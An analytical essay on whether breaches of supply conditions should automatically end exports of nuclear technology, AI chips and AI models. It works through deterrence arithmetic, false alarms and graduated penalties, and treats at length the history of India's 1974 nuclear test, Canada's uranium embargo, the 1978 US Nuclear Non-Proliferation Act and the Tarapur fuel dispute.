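# Whether one violation should automatically cut off supplies of nuclear technology, AI chips and AI models

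## How suppliers can respond to a breach, and when a fixed penalty deters

A supply regime is a set of rules under which suppliers sell a sensitive technology only to buyers who accept conditions on its use. Governments have sold nuclear reactors, fuel and equipment on such terms since the 1950s. The United States now attaches conditions to exports of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and companies that sell access to the models set their own terms. A buyer may have to admit inspectors, keep the goods out of a weapons programme, or promise not to pass them on. If the buyer breaks a condition, the supplier can overlook it, ask for an explanation, impose a penalty or stop selling. Some laws, and some proposals for AI agreements, make the cutoff automatic, so that a defined event ends supply without a new decision.

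Suppliers need conditions because the same technology serves permitted and forbidden ends. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. A cluster of AI chips can train a model to read medical scans or to guide weapons. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an intruder. Often, whether an activity is permitted depends on whether the buyer declares it. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) discusses Egypt's undeclared experiments with uranium and thorium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, allows such work if the country declares it and opens it to inspection. Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought it a major mistake to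 dismiss the experiments for that reason, since inspection would then lose its purpose.

The nuclear rules are spread across many treaties, inspection agreements and export guidelines, including those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow uses data on 22 agreements and notes that they contain no enforcement measures of their own. Individual governments nearly always decide for themselves whether to punish a violation.

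### Trigger, decision and resumption

Whoever drafts a penalty must decide what triggers it, who determines that the trigger has occurred, and how supply resumes. A rule can be strict on one point and flexible on another. For example, a law may specify the exact penalty but let a president decide whether a breach occurred.

Some violations that could trigger a cutoff are easier to establish than others. Seismographs around the world detect a nuclear test, but it takes an investigation to learn whether a data centre has let a forbidden customer use its chips. Goldschmidt treats failure to declare nuclear material, undeclared production of it, and obstruction of inspectors as clear breaches. He leaves it to inspectors to judge an accumulation of smaller problems, such as late access or discrepancies in the amount of material.

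The IAEA's statute puts several steps between evidence of a breach and any consequence. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member governments. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. This procedure gave uneven results between 2003 and 2005. The board declared Libya in non-compliance in March 2004 and Iran in September 2005. It made no such finding against Egypt or against South Korea, whose scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the agency. The Arms Control Association reported that the board expressed "serious concern" about South Korea, welcomed its cooperation and did not refer it to the Security Council. Goldschmidt considers both countries to have been plainly in breach. He attributes the leniency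 towards South Korea partly to politics, because Seoul was then taking part in the six-country talks on North Korea's weapons and a referral would have embarrassed everyone.

Drafters give less attention to the terms for resuming supply, although these determine whether a buyer has any reason to repair the damage. After admitting to years of secret weapons work, Libya gave up the programme and opened its sites. The IAEA board reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya the following month, and by the end of 2007 France and Libya had signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. Goldschmidt's proposal fixes the penalty in advance but lets a country avoid it by cooperating. The Security Council would resolve beforehand that any country the board finds in non-compliance must suspend its enrichment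 and reprocessing if it does not fully cooperate in correcting the breach.

A waiver is a formal decision not to apply a penalty or condition that the rules would otherwise require. The finding of breach stays on the record, and the waiver may last only for a limited time. In 1998, after US law had forced sanctions on India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests, Congress gave President Clinton a one-year waiver authority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions*.

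Suppliers can also change their conditions, even when the buyer has done nothing wrong. They can tighten terms retroactively, which means applying the new conditions to contracts, equipment or services agreed under older ones, or they can exempt the earlier agreements, which is called grandfathering. For example, a government that decides its reactor customers must accept wider inspections would be tightening terms retroactively if it withheld fuel from a reactor it sold ten years earlier until the customer agreed. Under grandfathering, it would require the wider inspections only for new orders.

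Short of ending supply, a supplier has a good many milder measures available. They run roughly in this order:

| Response | Effect on the buyer | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Deliveries continue while the buyer explains itself | A satisfactory answer |
| Warning with closer inspection | Deliveries continue under extra reporting or visits | A clean record for an agreed time |
| Fine | The buyer pays and keeps its supply | Payment |
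| Partial restriction | The supplier withholds new orders or the most sensitive items | Correction of the breach |
| Suspension | Deliveries stop while the supplier examines a suspected breach or the buyer corrects it | Clearance or correction |
| Termination | The contract ends, and the supplier may demand its equipment back | A new agreement |
| Permanent cut-off | The buyer gets nothing again | Nothing |

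The order is only approximate. A few months without fuel can hurt a country more than a large fine, and fines work better against companies than against governments, which can refuse to pay.

### When a penalty deters

Treat cheating as a gamble. Let G be the buyer's gain from cheating, d the chance that the supplier detects it, s the chance that the supplier applies the penalty once it has detected the breach, and L the buyer's loss if it does. Cheating does not pay when

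d × s × L > G.

Suppose G = 10, d = 0.5 and L = 40, with gain and loss in the same unit. If the penalty always follows detection, s is 1 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 40 = 20, twice the gain. If waivers lower s to 0.4, the expected loss is 8 and the buyer does better by cheating. The expected loss equals the gain at s = 0.5. Below that, the supplier would need better detection or a heavier loss to deter cheating. At s = 0.4 with the same detection rate, L would have to exceed 50.

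The formula assumes that the buyer cares only about average outcomes and knows the numbers. A government that believes its survival depends on a bomb may value G more highly than anything a supplier could take away. The buyer also acts on its own estimate of s, which it forms by watching what happened to others.

Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, analysed 625 threats of economic sanctions between 1945 and 2005. The target gave in, at least partly, in 134 cases. In the other 491, the threatening government imposed sanctions 285 times, or 58%. Using that rate in the example (s = 0.58) gives an expected loss of 11.6, which is barely enough to deter. The parallel is loose because the data cover all kinds of disputes, including trade quarrels, and a failed threat is not the same as a detected breach. The targets most afraid of a penalty also tend to yield before anyone imposes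 it, so stubborn targets are overrepresented among those sanctioned.

An average also hides differences between countries. Kaplow scored countries by the nuclear agreements they had joined and found that, among those that sought or held nuclear weapons, the ones with higher scores were less often threatened with sanctions or sanctioned. Among the pairs of countries where sanctions were a realistic prospect, they were about nine percentage points less likely when the score was one standard deviation above the average than when it was one below. NPT membership alone, however, was associated with more sanctions. A buyer that has joined many nuclear agreements may therefore reasonably assume a lower s than one that has joined few.

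### Tying the supplier's hands

A supplier that threatens to end supply loses nothing as long as the threat works. If the buyer cheats anyway, carrying out the threat means giving up sales, influence and perhaps an ally's goodwill to punish something already done. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that at this stage both sides want to undo the threat. A buyer who foresees this will take the threat less seriously from the start.

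Schelling's remedy was to give up freedom of choice. Suppose a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so he really will go no higher, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A government can do something similar through legislation. If the executive negotiates under a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change, its partners can see that it cannot concede.

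This is a reason to make a cut-off clause precise. Schelling wanted as little discretion as possible in carrying out a threat, because when the limits are vague both parties will find reasons to say that nobody has crossed them. The penalty should depend on visible acts rather than intentions, even if that makes it somewhat arbitrary, just as a rule may forbid carrying a weapon when the real worry is its use. His example of a threat that failed this test was an American plan of 1950 to raise or lower Marshall Plan aid according to how sound each recipient's policies were. Officials had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether they had cut anyone's allotment, and the recipients found the plan implausible.

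*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make such commitments believable. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, so that their own public will punish them if they back down. An automatic cut-off written into law is a way of tying hands, because a president who avoids it has to answer to the legislature that wrote it. Clinton faced this kind of backlash in May 1998, when he waived sanctions on several foreign firms doing business with Iran. In the Los Angeles Times article *GOP May Retaliate for Waiving of Sanctions*, a Republican staff member said that Congress would now refuse the administration discretion over anything. Clinton was willing to accept that backlash to grant the waivers.

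Another weakness Schelling saw is that the seller of the house can pay the third party to cancel the bet. With a statutory penalty, the legislature is the third party, and people who lose by the penalty can press it for relief. The law behind the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan bound the president, but Congress could still change it. The sanctions outlawed the government credit guarantees that American wheat farmers needed to compete for a large Pakistani purchase. Under pressure from the farmers, Congress rushed through an exemption for farm credits, according to FindLaw's *Congressional Sanctions Initiatives*.

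A supplier also has to promise to keep supplying buyers who follow the rules. In one of the small games at the end of Schelling's essay, a player gets the result he wants only by combining a threat to punish one move with a promise not to exploit the other. Likewise, L is a loss only if a buyer who follows the rules can count on being supplied. Retroactive tightening weakens that assurance, whatever its other merits. A customer who expects the terms to change anyway has less to lose by breaking them and more reason to build its own plants.

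### What an automatic penalty costs

The wheat exemption responded to harm at home, the most familiar objection to fixed penalties. Stuart Eizenstat, an under-secretary of state, told senators in September 1998 that the mandatory sanctions on India and Pakistan had worked against American trade and diplomacy. The Los Angeles Times reported that by then even John Glenn, the senator whose amendment had removed the president's discretion, agreed that the amendment was obsolete.

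A full cut-off also uses up the supplier's leverage. Once deliveries have ended for good, L for the next breach is zero, and no level of detection can make up for that. Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that leverage fades even when the supplier offers to lift the penalty. They propose that much of the cost of sanctions is the one-time expense of finding new partners or lines of business, rather than the continuing loss usually described, so a target that has already adjusted gains little from giving in. They offer this as a conjecture to explain why their data did not match the standard bargaining model. It is likely to hold best where another seller is available, and least where a buyer's equipment runs only on one supplier's fuel or parts.

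An automatic penalty can also discourage officials from reporting a breach. In April 1998 Clinton told a group of evangelical leaders that automatic sanctions create "enormous pressure" on an administration "to fudge an evaluation of the facts", according to Deseret News' *Clinton assails automatic sanctions*. He had an interest in saying so, as he was asking them to drop their support for a sanctions bill, and he did not admit that his own officials had fudged anything. But the mechanism is plausible, and it affects both parts of the chance s, which is the chance that officials make a formal finding once they have the evidence, multiplied by the chance that the penalty follows the finding. Suppose that with discretion they make the finding 90% of the time and impose the penalty after half of those findings. Then s is 0.45. An automatic rule raises the second figure to 100%. If officials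 who dread the consequence now make the finding only 40% of the time, s drops to 0.4 and the deterrent weakens. If they still make it 90% of the time, s doubles to 0.9. The rule's effect therefore depends on whether the people who make the finding can resist pressure from those who will have to deal with the penalty's consequences.

Goldschmidt wanted the IAEA board to treat every special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless the text said otherwise. Some governments might object that the agency's staff would then report serious breaches only in the annual review. He thought this risk was very low, because the staff could not risk covering up something that might later prove to be a hidden programme, and because the board could soften the consequence, as it had for Libya. The second reason holds only if no fixed penalty follows the finding, so his answer supports automatic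 findings much more strongly than automatic punishment.

### The cost of a false alarm

A supplier will sometimes find against a buyer who kept the rules, which the analysis so far has ignored. If 5% of 1,000 buyers cheat in a given year, and the supplier catches half of the cheats and wrongly accuses 2% of the honest buyers, it will accuse 25 of the 50 cheats and 19 of the 950 honest buyers. About 43% of its accusations (19 of 44) would then be false.

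A buyer who never cheats has a 98% chance of getting through any one year without a false alarm. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of a wrongful cut-off within the decade, a risk few governments would accept when building a power system.

As deterrence improves, fewer buyers cheat and a larger share of alarms are false. If only 1% of 1,000 buyers cheat, the supplier catches 5 of them and wrongly accuses about 20 others, so four in five alarms are false. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer protects a buyer from the penalty. Buyers are deterred by the extra risk that cheating adds, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With rates of 50% and 2%, the expected loss in the earlier example falls only from 20 to 19.2. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, it would fall to 8,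 and cheating would be worthwhile even if every alarm led to the penalty.

Investigating an alarm before cutting off a buyer can prevent most wrongful cut-offs. Suppose an alarm triggers only a suspension, and the inquiry that follows clears nine of every ten innocent buyers and confirms nine of every ten guilty ones. Then about 2 of some 24 cut-offs are wrongful, roughly 8%, and an honest buyer's risk of being cut off over ten years falls from 18% to 2%. The expected loss from cheating is still about 18, against a gain of 10. These figures are invented, and an inquiry staffed by officials who want to avoid imposing a penalty would do much worse. Suspension also leaves innocent buyers without deliveries until the inquiry clears them.

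### Permanent and temporary punishment

A buyer that is cut off loses mostly future trade, so L depends on how much the buyer cares about the future. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same parties meet again and again. The harshest simple strategy is to cooperate until the other side cheats, then never cooperate again. James Friedman worked out a version for firms that fix prices together. If the market price falls below the agreed level, each firm suspects cheating and returns permanently to ordinary competition.

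Suppose a buyer gets a benefit of 3 a year while it complies, 5 in a year when it cheats, and 1 a year with no supply. It values each year at a fraction δ (delta) of the year before, so a patient buyer has a δ close to 1. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating now and being cut off permanently from next year is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The buyer does at least as well by complying when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At δ = 0.8, complying is worth 15 and cheating 9, so the buyer complies; at δ = 0.4, complying is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so it cheats. If the buyer can get 2.5 a year from a substitute after the cut-off, δ must be at least 0.8 for it to comply. A government that is near the end of a weapons programme, or that expects to lose power within the year, may well have a δ below either threshold.

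In that world nobody cheats, because everyone would see it, so the punishment never happens. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked what changes when the evidence is noisy. Their firms cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they fight a price war, competing normally for a fixed number of periods, and then go back to restricting output. In equilibrium, the extra profit a firm would make today by overproducing is exactly offset by the greater risk of a price war. No firm ever cheats, so weak demand sets off every price war. The firms know this but still fight each one, because the restraint would collapse if they let a low price pass.

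The same reasoning applies to the buyer above. Suppose its δ is 0.9 and its chance of being cut off in a given year is 50% if it cheats and 2% if it does not. Without false alarms, the relationship is worth 20 more to the buyer than having no supply at all. Permanent cut-offs reduce that to about 17, since a mistake will eventually end the relationship. The threat is also much stronger than it needs to be, because a buyer that cheats gains 2 immediately but loses 7.3 in expected future trade. With a three-year cut-off, the expected loss is 2.2, which is just enough to deter cheating, and the relationship is worth about 19. A two-year cut-off would be too short. As long as the supplier cannot improve its evidence, the best punishment is the shortest one that still deters.

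A supplier can often improve its evidence, or at least insist on more of it before acting. Pearce, in a 1992 passage that *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces, warns that a milder penalty with a wider trigger is generally less efficient, because a wide trigger is worse at telling good behaviour from bad. Suppose the supplier in the example acts only on very strong evidence, and so catches 30% of cheats and wrongly accuses one honest buyer in a thousand. Even a permanent cut-off then still deters, and it leaves the relationship worth 19.8, more than the three-year penalty did on weaker evidence. A five-year cut-off on the strong evidence does slightly better, at 19.9. In this example, the quality of the evidence matters more than the length of the penalty.

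In Green and Porter's model, no price-fixing firm can gain by dropping out of a price war alone, so the punishment is self-enforcing. A government that refuses to sell reactors or chips gives up a sale every year it holds out, so it is always tempted to end the penalty early. But unlike the firms, it can single out the buyer it suspects.

### Starting small

Schelling was interested in irrevocable threats, but he also recommended breaking threats into smaller ones. In his example of foreign aid, the recipient may not believe a threat to end a whole programme, because ending it would obviously hurt both sides. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the donor can prove that it will carry out the threat on the first few occasions, when doing so does it little harm. A smaller penalty (L) can therefore come with a higher chance that the supplier applies it (s). With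 d at 0.5, a buyer that cheats loses 8 on average if the penalty is 40 and the supplier applies it 40% of the time, but 11.25 if the penalty is 25 and the supplier applies it 90% of the time. If the buyer gains 10 by cheating, only the smaller penalty deters it. The smaller penalty also leaves the buyer with something to lose next time.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found much the same pattern when she compared communities that share irrigation water, pasture and other common resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the institutions that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, with a light penalty for a first or minor offence and heavier penalties for serious or repeated ones. The users monitored one another, or employed guards who answered to them, so offences came to light early, while they were still small.

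That last condition is hard to meet in the supply of sensitive technology. Schelling's method needs an offence that comes in steps, and he noted that a cheat can exploit those steps by keeping each one too small to provoke a penalty when the only penalty is a large one. Some breaches have no steps. A farmer who takes water out of turn can give up his next turn, but a buyer that has copied an AI model's files in one go, or diverted enough plutonium for a weapon, already has what it wanted by the time the first light penalty arrives.

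## India's 1974 nuclear test and the tightening of existing contracts

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium it had extracted from the used fuel rods of CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied as aid. Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing and building the reactor and train its operators, while India would provide the site, materials and local labour. Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first load of uranium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), and the United States also supplied the heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons so efficiently that a reactor can run on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant.

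### What India had promised

India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It had promised the United States that the heavy water would serve research into atomic energy and its use "for peaceful purposes". Neither promise explicitly ruled out explosions. The IAEA did not yet exist in 1956, so neither supplier could ask for its inspectors.

Indira Gandhi's government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied any breach. This position was less strange in 1974 than it seems now, because engineers were studying nuclear blasts as a way to dig canals and release natural gas, and the NPT has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. The treaty allows only the established nuclear powers to carry out such explosions, but India had not signed it. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group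 in Washington, show that India had insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives.

The United States had objected in advance. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable written on the day of the test, recalled a 1970 note warning India that the United States would not accept explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. India disagreed. Schneider also reviewed Indian officials' statements about their plans and found no deceit, since they had spoken of studies without saying what action would follow. The 1970 note made the American view clear, but one party cannot amend an agreement by sending the other a warning. The Carnegie Endowment notes that India has since admitted it was testing a weapon design, which it had earlier denied. In 1974, however, a supplier had to show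 what India intended in order to prove a breach.

Schelling's advice to tie penalties to visible acts fits this case well. If India had promised not to explode any nuclear device, seismographs would have shown within hours that it had broken the promise.

Canada had some idea of the risk. Its inspectors returned from the CIRUS reactor in June 1968 worried by signs that India might be working towards a nuclear device. In 1972 its Atomic Energy Control Board thought that enough plutonium for a first bomb could easily go unnoticed in the figures for scrap and processing losses. *CANDU or CANDON'T* (Bratt 1998), a history of Canada's reactor sales, quotes officials who admitted they "knew that reactor was naked". Their commercial colleagues had argued that India would otherwise buy elsewhere.

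### Canada stops, the United States continues

Canada halted nuclear cooperation with India after the test and ended it in 1976. It also cut off Pakistan in the same period, although Pakistan had exploded nothing and had accepted inspections at its Canadian reactor. Bratt lists the cancelled business: C$12 million of heavy water, a C$6 million turbo-generator for India, a C$3.5 million fuel plant for Pakistan and more than C$1 million of spare parts. These total about C$22.5 million. By comparison, Canada lost over C$130 million on a single reactor it delivered to Argentina, because the contract capped the allowance for inflation. The cancellations therefore cost Canada little directly. The greater damage was to future orders, such as a second Argentine reactor that went to a West German firm in 1979, and to Canada's reputation as a reliable supplier.

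The United States had less to do with CIRUS, but it had more at stake at Tarapur, a power station near Bombay with two 200-megawatt reactors. It was the station's only fuel supplier. In a 1978 message to Congress, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, President Carter explained that the United States had agreed to supply all the fuel the station required and that India had agreed to use no other fuel there. After the test, the United States kept shipping fuel to Tarapur, which was under international inspection and had played no part in the explosion.

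### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

Congress changed the terms for everyone on 10 March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, written by Senator John Glenn. The act added several sections to the Atomic Energy Act, three of which matter here.

Section 127 sets conditions for each export. The buyer must keep the goods under IAEA inspection, protect them against theft, not use them for any kind of nuclear explosive, and ask for American consent before reprocessing, the chemical treatment that separates plutonium from used fuel. The section closes the gap that India had used. The U.S. Code also applies these conditions to material and facilities "previously exported" under the same cooperation agreement, so a buyer that wants new fuel must accept them for the fuel it has already received.

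Section 128 requires full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, not just imported items. It applies to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states, including those with existing contracts. Buyers got a grace period, which ended on 10 September 1979 for filing applications and on 10 March 1980 for shipping. The president can waive the condition, but Congress then gets a new chance to object about once a year, when it receives the first new licence after each twelve-month period.

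Section 129 comes closest to an automatic cut-off. As U.S. Code's *Title 42* now gives it, nuclear exports must end to any country without recognised nuclear weapons that the president finds to have done one of the following after 10 March 1978:

- exploded a nuclear device
- ended or repudiated IAEA safeguards
- materially violated a safeguards agreement
- carried on nuclear work of direct significance for making explosives, without enough progress towards stopping it.

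The United States must also end exports to any country at all that materially violates its US cooperation agreement, or that helps another country towards a bomb and hasn't made enough progress towards stopping that help. With some exceptions, the same applies to any country that agrees to transfer reprocessing technology to a country without the bomb.

The triggers are fairly exact, but the president has much discretion over whether they stop exports. No cutoff takes effect until the president makes a finding, and the section sets no deadline for one. The president can also keep exports going by determining that stopping them would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims or would otherwise endanger national security. That determination must be before Congress for sixty days before it takes effect. Under the original law, Congress could block it with a concurrent resolution,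 which needs only a majority in each chamber. Since 2008 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both chambers. For most triggers, the section does not specify how a buyer can regain supply.

Section 129 did not cover India's 1974 test, which had prompted the law, because the test took place before the section's starting date. But sections 127 and 128 rewrote the contract for a power station that had not been involved in the test. To keep its fuel supply, India had to open every peaceful nuclear site to inspectors, including those it had built itself, and it refused.

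### The dispute over Tarapur's fuel

Four decisions on fuel for Tarapur followed the Act. The station normally used a little under 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year.

| Date | Uranium | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 1978 | 7,638 kg | Carter authorised the export after the regulator referred it to him |
| March 1979 | 16,804 kg | The regulator granted a licence |
| June 1980 | 39,718 kg | Carter authorised the export after the regulator declined to license it |
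| December 1986 | 19,859 kg | The State Department recommended refusal of a request made in 1981 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the independent regulator that licenses nuclear exports. Its chairman, John Ahearne, had voted for the 1979 licence because Morarji Desai, then India's prime minister, had turned away from nuclear explosions. By 1980 Desai had left office, and Gandhi had returned and had not ruled out further tests. In May the commission took up two applications for 19,858.8 kg each. It concluded, by four votes to none, that it could not make the findings the law required. Its order and the members' opinions are in the file with Shea's *Correction Notice to SECY-80-238, Proposed Exports of Fuel and Components to Tarapur* (1980).

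The dispute was largely about dates. India's agent had filed the first application in November 1977 and the second on 17 August 1979, three and a half weeks before the filing deadline. The State Department held that both were exempt from the full-scope condition because the agent had filed in time and had reasonably expected to ship before March 1980. The commission answered that Congress had wanted a "guillotine". On the department's reading, officials could delay an early application for years and the condition would still not apply. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky observed that whether it applied would then depend on when the exporter would have liked to ship. The department itself had told Congress in 1978 that buyers must have full inspection within two years to be supplied after that. The commission's argument seems stronger to me, but drafters could have avoided the dispute by specifying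 that only the shipment date counted.

Carter authorised both lots on 19 June and gave several reasons in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980). Continuing supply would keep the two governments talking and keep the American fuel already in India under inspection. Stopping would let India argue that the United States had broken the agreement and so released it from its duty not to reprocess that fuel. He also wanted good relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He met the statutory test for overriding the commission but insisted that he was setting no precedent, because in his view the applications fell within the grace period.

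Gilinsky also took the threat of reprocessing seriously, but drew the opposite lesson. India held about 200 tons of American fuel, from which it could separate more than a ton of plutonium, and had made clear that it would consider itself free to do so if deliveries stopped. He wrote that India held the fuel "hostage". The new shipments would eventually enlarge that stock by about a fifth. He also noted that Tarapur had enough fuel to run until the beginning of 1983, and that the two lots would extend this to about 1985. A refusal in 1980 would therefore have left more than two years for bargaining before the station ran short. But Carter worried that India might treat the refusal itself as a breach, however much fuel it had, and Gilinsky's figures do not rule that out.

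Congress could still have stopped the export if both chambers had voted against it. The House voted against it by 298 to 98 on 18 September, but six days later the Senate let the shipment through by 48 to 46. Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One before the Senate vote, according to the newspaper reports in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

Gilinsky had predicted that other countries would soon ask for similar exemptions. At Tarapur, at least, the United States did not repeat the exception. India's agent asked for another year's fuel in September 1981, and the State Department eventually advised against it, according to a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1986). By then the dispute was less urgent, because the United States and India had agreed in 1982 that France would supply the fuel instead, with inspections at the station continuing. The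 United States could therefore apply its law without shutting down Tarapur or releasing India from its obligations, but only because another supplier was willing to sell on the old terms.

### Canada's uranium embargo

In December 1974 Canada announced that buyers must give binding assurances against any explosive use, for the lifetime of the goods, and must obtain Canadian consent before reprocessing the material, enriching it to high levels or transferring it. It asked existing customers to accept these terms. On 22 December 1976 the foreign minister, Don Jamieson, added a requirement for full-scope safeguards, for future contracts only, in a statement that the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977). Jamieson also said that Canada would end shipments to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device, and he mentioned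 no waiver. He accepted that Canada would lose out commercially by moving ahead of other suppliers.

Canada exempted existing contracts from the stricter condition but not from its 1974 terms. Around the start of 1977, after two years of talks without agreement, it stopped uranium shipments to the European Community, Japan and others that had not accepted those terms, though it had accused none of them of a breach. On 3 February the Community appealed to Ottawa to keep up supplies. The Press' *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (1977) reported that West Germany was in particular difficulty because it had to deliver its uranium to the Soviet Union for enrichment by a fixed date. West Germany could not settle on its own, because uranium moved freely within the Community and Canada therefore needed terms that also covered France. France had its own nuclear weapons and rejected both the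 NPT and IAEA inspection.

The embargo lasted about a year. In November 1977, an interim agreement with the United States gave Canada a say over Canadian uranium that passed through American plants to third countries. NZPA-Reuter reported that this cleared the way for shipments to Japan and Europe. Canada reached an agreement with Europe on 16 January 1978 and with Japan early in the same year.

*Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1978) sets out the European terms, which depend partly on when the uranium was shipped. The Community promised not to make nuclear explosives from any material under the agreement, regardless of shipment date. For uranium shipped after 20 December 1974, the date of Canada's first announcement, it also promised to notify and consult Canada before reprocessing or enriching beyond 20%. For older shipments, Canada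 could only ask for talks. Canada did not obtain a veto over the newer uranium during the interim period, and the Community could reprocess it if the need arose. Britain got up to eighteen months to bring its inspection agreement into force. France could process Canadian uranium for others but would not use any itself until it had an agreement with the IAEA.

This seems a sensible way to divide the burden. An honest buyer loses nothing by promising never to build a bomb, so that promise can cover everything. A duty to consult interferes with the buyer's fuel plans, and here it reached back only to the day buyers had fair notice of it. But customers in good standing went without deliveries while the two sides worked this out, which remains hard to defend.

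Soon after settling with Canada, the Community risked a second embargo, this time on American uranium, unless it agreed to talks on revised safeguards within about a month of the American Act's signing. NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reports that Roy Jenkins, the president of the Community's Commission, was reasonably sure of avoiding an embargo but less sure of meeting the deadline.

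### India's programme after the cut-off

The Canadian cut-off hurt India's power programme more than its weapons programme. Canada had sold India two power reactors for Rajasthan, ordered in 1963 and 1966. The first took ten years from order to operation and was finished before the test. The second, which India finished without Canada, took fifteen years and started up in 1981. India went on to build more reactors from the Canadian design.

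CIRUS kept running until 2010. It was India's main source of weapons plutonium until a larger reactor, Dhruva, took over in the 1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear weapons. Canada had little left to withhold from CIRUS because the reactor burned natural uranium, the original agreement had allowed India to make the fuel itself, and the heavy water was already there. A cut-off works only where the buyer still needs the supplier, and by 1974 India needed Canada for its power stations.

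India did not test again until 1998, but the pause is weak evidence that the cut-off worked. Desai had his own reasons for restraint, and the United States was still authorising fuel for the first six years. Continued American supply did not achieve its declared aim either. When the Senate let the 1980 shipment through, the White House hoped it would help bring all of India's nuclear facilities under inspection, but India never agreed to that. When an Indian test finally met the terms of section 129 in 1998, there was almost nothing left to cut off because American fuel supplies had long since stopped.

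### Whether suppliers may change the terms of old deals

The strongest reason for tightening contracts retroactively is that nuclear goods last a long time. CIRUS ran for fifty years under a clause officials wrote in 1956, before any inspections had taken place, and its plutonium will outlast every government involved. Conditions that apply only to new orders miss the equipment most likely to cause trouble, because the oldest agreements tend to have the weakest terms. Jamieson argued that Canada had a responsibility to act where it had the power to, which meant over its own exports.

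Suppliers can also learn after signing a contract that its wording is unreliable. Before India's 1974 test, a supplier might have believed that "peaceful purposes" excluded explosions, but afterwards nobody could rely on that reading. That problem affected every contract with similar wording, however trustworthy the buyer. It supports asking West Germany and Japan to promise not to make explosives. But the test gave suppliers no new information about whether either country could safely reprocess fuel, so it does not justify everything that followed. Canada's claim to have been surprised is also weaker than it looks, given what its inspectors saw in 1968.

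India, however, had relied on the original deal. It had made the United States Tarapur's only supplier because the United States had promised to meet all its needs. Under general treaty law, a government cannot use its own legislation to excuse a failure to perform, so India had some grounds to argue that a halt would release it from its own promises. The United States might have replied that India had misused the heavy water first, but that was a different contract, and Washington had weakened this objection by shipping fuel for years after the explosion. Retroactive tightening can therefore put the supplier in breach and free the buyer from the controls the supplier wanted to strengthen. Carter authorised the sale of two more years of fuel partly to avoid that.

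Reliance matters more the longer the investment lasts. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that its supplier will interrupt deliveries to change the terms. Over a reactor's thirty-year life, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. A buyer who expects this has reason to stockpile fuel, look for a second supplier and build its own plants. The 1978 agreement with Europe addressed stockpiling by broadly limiting Canadian deliveries to the Community's current needs.

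It is harder to say how much the fear of interruption pushed buyers towards self-sufficiency. India became more self-sufficient, but it had wanted that long before 1974 and would probably have pursued it anyway, if more slowly. Europe and Japan went back to buying from Canada. They had few better options, particularly because the United States was asking for similar terms at the same time.

Glenn argued for acting alone. Rydell (1999), in *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth*, quotes him asking where the world's nuclear rules would be if America had waited for every supplier to agree. Glenn cited full-scope safeguards as a condition that began with one country and spread. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had formed in response to India's test, did adopt that condition in 1992. Rydell is not neutral, because he helped Glenn draft a later sanctions law, but the sequence is right.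 However, the Group's decision came fourteen years after the American Act, and in that time France was free to fuel Tarapur.

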